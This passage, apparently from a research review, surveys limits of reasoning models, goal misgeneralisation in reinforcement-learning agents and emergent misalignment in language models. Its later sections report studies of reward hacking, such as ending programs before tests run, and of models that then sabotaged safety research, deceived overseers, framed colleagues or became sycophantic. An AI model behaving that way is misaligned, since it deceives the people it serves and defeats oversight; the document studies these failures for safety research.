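Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, raised hopes that such limits would disappear. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

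On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and neither kind solved any of the hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

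*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the test's puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The study still marked every answer to the impossible puzzles as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised the same objection.

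Lawsen also argued that long solutions ran into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, more than the 64,000 the models could write. This can't explain most of the Hanoi results, because most models failed before nine disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen attributed the failures below that limit to models cutting their answers short on purpose, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, found no truncated answers and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

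When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, and the models had probably seen this standard exercise many times. Still, asking for a program tests whether a model knows the procedure without also requiring it to write out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

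A sudden collapse in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a small, constant error rate can produce one. The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each added disk, so a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time solves seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks 2%. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar collapses on nine puzzles, using newer models such as GPT-5 Pro. The paper suggests that accuracy should decline gradually if a model is genuinely reasoning, and that a sharp drop points to pattern matching, but its own formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts a sharp drop from a constant error rate. A constant error rate does not explain the reduced effort that Shojaee and colleagues observed.

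### Running the procedure as code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measures the difference between carrying out a procedure in text and running it as code. Models have to reconstruct a hidden rule made of many terms, one term at a time. Each term is on when its own switch and a particular set of three inputs are all 1, and the rule's output is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and has to find the three inputs in the next term. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

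To find the new term, the model first has to subtract the effect of the known ones. If an example's output is 1 and an odd number of known terms are on, the new term must be off. With 255 known terms, this takes thousands of easy checks, all of them necessary. The researchers generated the rules at random, so the models could not have memorised them. They also designed the examples so that a model could not succeed by ignoring the known terms.

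They tested two advanced models, Sol 5.6 from OpenAI and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, both set to reason at length. With 15 known terms and no tools, Sol found the next term in all 10 trials and Opus in 6 of 10. With 127 terms, each succeeded in 3 of 100 trials. With 255, Sol succeeded once in 100 trials and Opus never did. When the models could write and run code, they solved between 88% and 100% of the problems at 127 and 255 terms. The lowest score, Sol's 44 out of 50, counts four server errors as failures.

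The benefit came from having a computer carry out the steps exactly; knowing how to write the program was not enough. In a follow-up, smaller models solved a step by writing and running a program. The researchers then disabled the code tool and gave them the next step, with the working program still in view. Accuracy fell to chance, and three opportunities to revise the answer did not help.

Tools also change what the model has to generalise. It needs to write a short program, which is much the same for 15 terms as for 255, instead of staying accurate through thousands of checks itself. The interpreter runs the program correctly at either size.

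### What small-model limits say about frontier systems

Most of the failures above come from small models, artificial tasks or systems without tools. Frontier systems have since done well on problems designed to be unfamiliar. When the ARC-AGI-3 test launched, humans could solve all of its interactive environments and frontier models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard one.

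The 30-point difference between the two runs came from the set-up around the same model, so the score measures the whole system and not just the trained network. It is also unclear how much of the improvement since March is generalisation, because developers had eight months to train on similar environments, and any such training would have made the test more familiar. Either way, treating the March score as a lasting limit would have been a mistake.

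The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence, because the models could not have been trained on proofs that did not yet exist. In September, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Koplow and colleagues cite it as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to reason out of distribution. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

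New proofs can still rely heavily on familiar parts. Also in October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), written by experts who reviewed the proof, reports that it rests on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited. This fits the idea that chain of thought combines known steps, although some of the combinations are now far beyond anything in the experiments on small models.

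None of this contradicts the theorems about transformers, which limit only a single pass. A system that writes a long proof makes many passes, and it can leave exact calculation to a program. The limit still matters when a model answers immediately, and it helps predict which parts of a task a model should write out or hand to a tool.

Checking each step makes an even bigger difference. A system that gets each step of a task right 90% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 3 times in 100,000. If a reliable checker examines each step and the system can make up to ten independent attempts at it, the chance of getting stuck on any one step is one in ten billion, and the system will almost always finish. Because the checker catches errors before they build up, a modest success rate on single steps is enough for very long tasks.

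The model must still propose the right step often enough for the checker to find it. Koplow and colleagues argue more generally that a search stays efficient only if the chance of proposing a correct next step does not fall towards zero as the problem gets deeper. In their experiment without tools, that chance fell to about the level of guessing.

The checker also has to be reliable on unfamiliar cases. The proof-checking language Lean, in which OpenAI also released a version of the Unique Games proof, applies fixed logical rules, so it is as reliable on new kinds of argument as on old ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. With such a checker, a system can publish only valid proofs even if the model's own judgement generalises poorly and most of the proofs it produces are invalid.

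Many tasks have no such checker, and the usual substitute is a person or another trained model. Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and a judge accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the judge will accept 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Producing more answers doesn't improve this proportion. If the judge is a trained model, its error rate may also rise on cases unlike those in its training data.

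Success in mathematics and programming is therefore limited evidence about tasks that depend on judgement. It shows that AI systems can find answers far from their training examples when something else reliably rejects the bad ones. No program can check as reliably whether an AI system gave fair advice or was open about its doubts, so the system's conduct in those cases depends much more on whether the judgement it learned in training carries over to the new situation.

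## Goal misgeneralisation and the influence of architecture on learned goals

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong purpose. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent takes actions and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward.

### Telling it apart from other failures

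*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation and a formal definition, which compares two explanations of a sequence of moves *τ*. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward function, and averaging the probability of *τ* over possible reward functions gives *p*ₐgₜ(*τ*). In the second, the agent is only following some fixed rule with no aim, and the probability of *τ* is *p*ₔₑᵥ(*τ*). An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and *p*ₐgₜ(*τ*) is, on average, higher than *p*ₔₑᵥ(*τ*).

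Langosco and colleagues used a small grid to test a method for estimating the probability that an agent is goal-directed. The method gave 0.9999 for an agent that walked efficiently to where its target used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck after starting elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers instead judge by watching what the agent does.

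Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the model must still be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would make it succeed. If an agent could recognise a coin only beside a wall, and brief extra training would not fix that, Shah and colleagues would call it a loss of capability. Their definition also requires that some other goal describes the model's behaviour well, but not that the model represents a goal internally or wants anything.

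One of their examples shows the difference between pursuing the wrong goal and being confused. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training a partner always visited them correctly, so the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe the penalties and would have earned more by standing still.

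The reward in this example was correct, so the failure differs from those caused by a badly specified reward, where the agent scores well on it but does something its designers dislike. An agent that misgeneralises its goal scores badly even on the reward its designers wrote.

### CoinRun

The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. Each level had a new layout, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The goals "get the coin" and "go to the right" therefore earned the same reward.

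At test time the researchers put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it and continued competently to the end of the level. It collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent would by accident if the coin were invisible, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

The agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, so the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. The agent's network also contained a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The part of the network that chose actions had therefore learned the wrong goal of going right, while the critic had learned a different wrong goal, reaching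 the wall, even though both were trained on the same correct reward.

Varying the coin's position in training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. The agent had learned to run and jump in unfamiliar levels by training on thousands of different layouts, but it could learn that the coin was the goal only if the coin's position also varied.

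The 2% figure does not hold in other games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

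Their theory explains why rare levels may have no effect on the goal an agent learns. If the reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal, though the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

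Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose concentrating training on levels with high regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels that expose that goal. In the maze where the cheese usually sits in a corner, agents trained this way learned the right goal when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. These methods still require a correct reward on the unusual levels, some way to find or create such levels, and good estimates of regret. In a game with keys and chests, one of the methods estimated regret poorly and did worse than ordinary training.

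### Would a misaligned system also be confused?

Goal misgeneralisation would be less worrying if any situation strange enough to break a system's alignment also broke its competence, leaving it harmless. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an argument that suggests this may be true. He reasoned that gradient descent makes a part of a model competent only by using it in training, so a part that never does anything in training cannot be intelligent. The forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* restates this as the "aligned or benign" conjecture, which holds that if an agent trained on an aligned loss is too far out of distribution to be aligned, "it won't act intelligently either".

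The conjecture goes further than Christiano's argument, which concludes that a harmful failure has to reuse, under different conditions, machinery that was active in training. In CoinRun, running, jumping and avoiding enemies were all active in training. They still worked at test time because they didn't depend on the coin being at the right-hand end of the level, which was all that changed. CoinRun is therefore a counterexample to the conjecture for small agents, but it is consistent with Christiano's argument.

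The agent with the flipped view shows that the conjecture can hold for some changes. Its skills and its goal both failed because both depended on reading the image correctly. The outcome depends more on which features a change disturbs than on how large the change is.

For the conjecture to be true of large models, every change that led a model to the wrong goal would also have to disrupt its knowledge, language and planning. This could happen if goals and skills relied on all the same features, or if the training that shaped the model's goals covered every kind of situation in which the model stays competent. Neither seems likely for today's language models, because the examples that shape their conduct cover far less than their pretraining text does. One reply in the forum discussion makes the similar point that the abstractions alignment relies on may fail sooner than those that capabilities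 rely on.

One harmless example comes from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had apparently inferred that it should always ask a question first. The worked examples were in the prompt, so this tests what the model inferred from them, not a goal that training had built into its weights.

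Another reply is to make the conjecture true by design, with a detector that shuts the system down in unfamiliar situations. For example, a factory robot would stop if it opened an emergency exit and saw bright daylight. But some dangerous changes look ordinary. A detector that looks for strange images could easily miss a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, because all the objects in it are familiar.

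### Which goal an agent learns

When several goals earn the same reward, inductive bias determines which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, or that they can achieve more often. In their version of the keys-and-chests game, only opening chests earned reward, but each chest needed a key, so collecting keys was a frequent step towards reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key, though half of them were useless.

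In another of their experiments, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, which matched the original goal in colour and shape respectively. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found that the explanation for this apparent preference for colour was more complicated.

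The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using only the green grid. A red line on a black background is invisible in that grid, so such an agent will choose a yellow gem over a red line. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, but others still chose the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes.

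The grid an agent relied on explained only about half of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably never see that behaviour.

### Predicting goals from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young studied how goals form when training has more than one stage, as it does for language models. They trained convolutional networks with 4.8 million weights to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, which produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

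The test mazes each contained two objects, including some with new colours and shapes. There were 24 possible objects and so 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. Nothing in training required its choices to be consistent, since no training maze had offered these agents two objects. To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score, separately for each agent. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

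*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*score*(A) − *score*(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, they were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, many of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It shows that the agents' preferences were fairly coherent, but not that anyone could have predicted them from the training, because the scores came from each agent's own test choices.

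Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were black too.

Early goals also persisted. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although they no longer earned any reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned the new feature less well. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross favoured red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

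Brown and Young developed a model called latent policy gradients to predict such effects from the training history. It replaces the network with ten adjustable numbers, *w*. An object's value is *v* = *φ* · *Sw*, where *φ* lists the object's features and *S*, the saliency matrix, determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature. The agent is more likely to go to objects with higher values. The model simulates each training stage by adjusting *w* to increase expected reward until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. The second stage starts with the final *w* from the first.

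A simplified calculation shows how this produces the observed effects. In the fitted model, the target is about 1.43 and the learning rates are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. Suppose that all values start at zero and that learning about one feature never affects another. At each stage, the goal's two features then split the value still needed to reach the target, in proportion to their learning rates.

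| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

In the third row, red is already worth 0.81 when the second stage begins, so the agent tends to go to the red cross from the start and learns less about its shape. The final value of a cross is less than half what it is when the cross comes first. The real agents showed the same kind of order effect when their two goals shared a feature, and no strong effect when they didn't.

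The full model has 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young left out the possibility of reaching neither object. Both scores are for the data used to fit the model, but a version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance. The order of training mattered less than the examples might suggest. A variant that treated both stages as simultaneous had an average error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model. A variant that ignored the first stage had an error of 0.204, so what an agent had trained on mattered considerably more than the order.

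Each training history was run with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that another seed could change an individual agent's preferences. Patterns across many agents are more reliable than the preferences of any one agent. It is unknown whether these patterns extend to language models, but emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad bad behaviour, is another reason to study how training stages interact.

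### How much the architecture explains

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. That can only be part of the explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also trained convolutional agents with the same algorithm, and those agents favoured the yellow gem. The objects also matter. In Brown and Young's fitted model, red and blue both have higher learning rates than diamond, so different shapes might have reversed the overall result.

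One of the studies they cite for the bias, Feinman and Lake's *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), also gives a large role to training data. Its convolutional architecture made a preference for shape easy to learn, but the network still had to learn it from examples, needing as few as six for each of eight categories.

The best way to isolate the effect of architecture is to change it and keep the task fixed. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) did this for image classification. In the training images, colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label equally well, but in the test images they no longer agreed. A feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image, all relied overwhelmingly on colour, though the convolutional network did so slightly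 less. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that which cue a network prefers depends on the cues and not the architecture. They argue that colour is simpler to describe, so many more settings of the weights implement a rule based on it.

Studies of more realistic images are harder to interpret. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that a vision transformer favoured shape over texture more than traditional convolutional networks did. It used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted only answers that matched one or the other. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show that such tests can mislead, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. On a widely used set of these images, convolutional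 networks free to choose any label identified only 4% of shapes and 21% of textures. In a different task, labelling every pixel of a street scene, *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that architecture had almost no effect on how the cues ranked in importance.

Few studies make this comparison for agents. The closest is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that agents can learn to track the paddle instead of the ball. One alteration to Pong freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent. People usually did better on the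 altered games, while most agents did much worse.

Part of the study kept the training algorithm fixed and compared an ordinary convolutional agent with agents that work from the objects in the picture. Colour changes had very little effect on the object-based agents. Those that used decision trees lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of 15 games, but all the object-based agents did badly on most changes to how a game works. An agent's architecture can evidently remove one misleading cue, such as colour, but leave others. Blüml and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture matters more than changing the algorithm. However, their object-based agents also received different inputs, and a lower score doesn't show which goal an agent was pursuing.

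Brown and Young's method could provide a more direct test. Researchers could give the same sequences of goals to convolutional, feedforward and transformer agents, with several random seeds for each, and compare the fitted learning rates for shape and colour. If crosses ranked above red in all three, the images or the task would probably explain the preference. If the ranking changed with the network, the architecture would explain much more of it.

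## Predicting behaviour in new domains from behaviour in trained ones

Developers cannot test a model in every situation it will meet, so it would help if its behaviour in its training domain predicted its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers first found a precise relationship of this kind in image classifiers, and in November 2026 a study reported a similar one for bad behaviour in language models. Both studies compared several architectures on the same data, so they are also evidence about how much architecture matters.

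### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 image classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. For many pairs of distributions, plotting each classifier's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy gave points close to a single line. For example, they tested 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, on a newer set that other researchers had collected in nearly the same way. A line relating accuracy on the two sets fitted with an R² of 0.997.

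Classifiers were usually less accurate out of distribution (OOD) than in distribution (ID), but the drop was predictable because plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy gave approximately a straight line. Changing a classifier's architecture, size, training time or amount of training data moved it along this line but rarely off it.

The points form a straight line only after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹. This is the inverse of Φ(*z*), the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below *z*. It turns 16% into −1, 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is as large a step as going from 50% to about 61%.

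Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this produces a line. Suppose a classifier gives each image a score and sorts the images into two classes by whether the score is above zero. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, accuracy depends only on how many standard deviations the centre of the curve is from zero. This distance is the probit of the accuracy. Now suppose the new images have the same spread but the two classes are only 70% as far apart. Every classifier's distance shrinks to 70%, so all of them lie on a line with slope 0.7. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, the distance falls from 1.64 to 1.15, which lowers its accuracy to 87.5%. A classifier with 80% accuracy drops to about 72%.

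The new images may also differ in a random direction unrelated to the classifiers. In the model, this moves classifiers off the line, but the effect is small when the images have many dimensions. The proof covers only linear classifiers on artificial data.

### Where the line breaks

On other shifts, ID accuracy predicted very little. In one task, classifiers had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern on a language task.

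The strength of the correlation depends on the kind of shift, even when the images are the same. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, as their theoretical model had predicted. Pretraining can also change the trend, as it did on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where classifiers pretrained on a larger image collection followed a different line from those trained only on wildlife.

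*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, so that classifiers that do better on in-distribution data do worse on out-of-distribution data. Finding a linear relationship between the two under one distribution shift therefore doesn't guarantee that there will be one under another.

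### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave harmfully in many other domains, which is called emergent misalignment. Unlike in goal misgeneralisation, the training examples themselves are bad, and the surprise is how broadly they affect the model's behaviour.

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). The fine-tuned GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored. It did so 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did.

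Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. On the standard questions, at least, neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The misalignment therefore depended on both the flawed code and what the examples implied about the assistant writing it.

Training data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside those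 fields.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They found directions in its internal activity that became more active after training on bad advice, including one linked to toxic characters in its pretraining text. Shifting the original model's activity in that direction made it misaligned, and shifting a misaligned model's activity the opposite way suppressed the misalignment. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining, which affects its answers on every topic.

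### Emergent misalignment from reward hacking

Developers may accidentally reward a model for cheating, even though they would not deliberately train it on bad advice. This cheating, called reward hacking, exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that learned to reward hack in coding environments from the company's production training. CyberScoop reported that learning to cheat also led the model to sabotage safety research, cooperate with hackers and frame colleagues.

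In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the possible cheats in the prompt. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misalignment scores, each an average of ten measures, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, and did not rise this way in runs that never learned to cheat. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had not learned to cheat.

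Other attempts had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models that cheated consistently but became misaligned only some of the time. Describing cheating as acceptable had no measurable benefit. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making the model broadly misaligned. How far cheating leads to other misbehaviour, if at all, evidently depends on the model and the training set-up.

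### A shared line for language models

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this spread follows a line like the one for image classifiers. The paper defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture. It measures a persona as the percentage of a model's answers that another language model judges to show it.

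The study covers two personas, one unsafe and one sycophantic. For the unsafe persona, the researchers fine-tuned models on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social problems. For the sycophantic persona, they trained models to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine, and also tested them on finance, security and sports. They used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Four were transformers (Llama-3, OLMo-3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5), and the fifth, Falcon Mamba, was a state-space model.

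They varied the learning rate by a factor of a million in every model, and in the larger Qwen model they also varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings. For each pair of domains, they fitted

Φ⁻¹(*p*ₙₑw) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*ₜᵣₐᵢₙₑd)

where the two *p*s are the rates of the persona in the new and trained domains, *α* is the intercept and *β* is the slope. For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on DIY, one line fitted all five models with an R² of 0.97. R² was at least about 0.9 for all ten pairs of domains with the unsafe persona and for the four in which sycophancy training used legal questions.

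The slope changed little under common ways of restraining training, such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how the weights can change. In the larger Qwen model, neither changed a slope by more than 0.13. These methods reduced unsafe advice in new domains mainly by making the model learn less of it in the trained domain.

Fitting known results is easier than predicting new ones, so Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² fell to 0.67 for the unsafe persona but was 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests for the unsafe persona, R² was below 0, which means the prediction was worse than guessing the fifth model's own average.

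The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas, so the gap between R² values of 0.67 and 0.94 exaggerates the practical difference. R² measures the error relative to how much the rates vary, so it can be very low when they hardly vary. In the worst case, predicting OLMo-3's cooking advice from its sports advice, R² was −6.81 but the error was 14 points.

### Training only some of the layers

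Choosing which layers to train had a much larger effect on the unsafe persona. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiments while updating only three consecutive layers. For medical to DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models.

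The table shows what these two slopes imply if both lines have an intercept of −1, a value chosen only for illustration. At a rate of 80% in the trained domain, the probit is 0.84. With a slope of 0.63, the predicted probit in the new domain is −1 + 0.63 × 0.84 = −0.47, which is a rate of about 32%. With a slope of 0.37, it is −0.69, a rate of about 25%.

| Rate in trained domain | Rate in new domain, slope 0.63 | Rate in new domain, slope 0.37 |
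|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 9% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | 32% | 25% |
| 95% | 51% | 35% |

Below 50%, the lower slope gives the higher rate in the new domain, so the slope alone does not show which method is safer. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of runs whose rates in the trained domain were within two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers gave less unsafe advice in the new domain 63% of the time, with a median difference of only 2 points. The method helped most when the models had learned the bad behaviour well. When both runs gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the trained domain, training the last layers did better in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points.

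It did not help with sycophancy. Models were about as sycophantic in the new domains as in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained. One possible reason is that the new questions differed from the training questions only in topic. In the published training examples about law and medicine, users give their name and state a mistaken belief, and the questions about finance, security and sports may take the same form.

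Nobody knows why late layers spread unsafe behaviour less. If certain layers held the features responsible for broad behaviour, directly altering the activity in those layers should produce a similar pattern. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried this in the larger Qwen model, altering the middle layers had the strongest effect, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

Training late layers may also limit the spread of useful skills. When the same model was trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, performance on other kinds of text and in other languages again had a lower slope when the later layers were the ones trained.

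### How much the architecture matters here

Researchers can prove or measure differences between state-space models and transformers in copying, recall and state tracking. The spread of unsafe advice seems to depend much less on architecture. Falcon Mamba has no attention, yet it followed roughly the same lines as the transformers. The clearest exception was OLMo-3, a transformer, which had a slope of 0.16 from sports to medical advice, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

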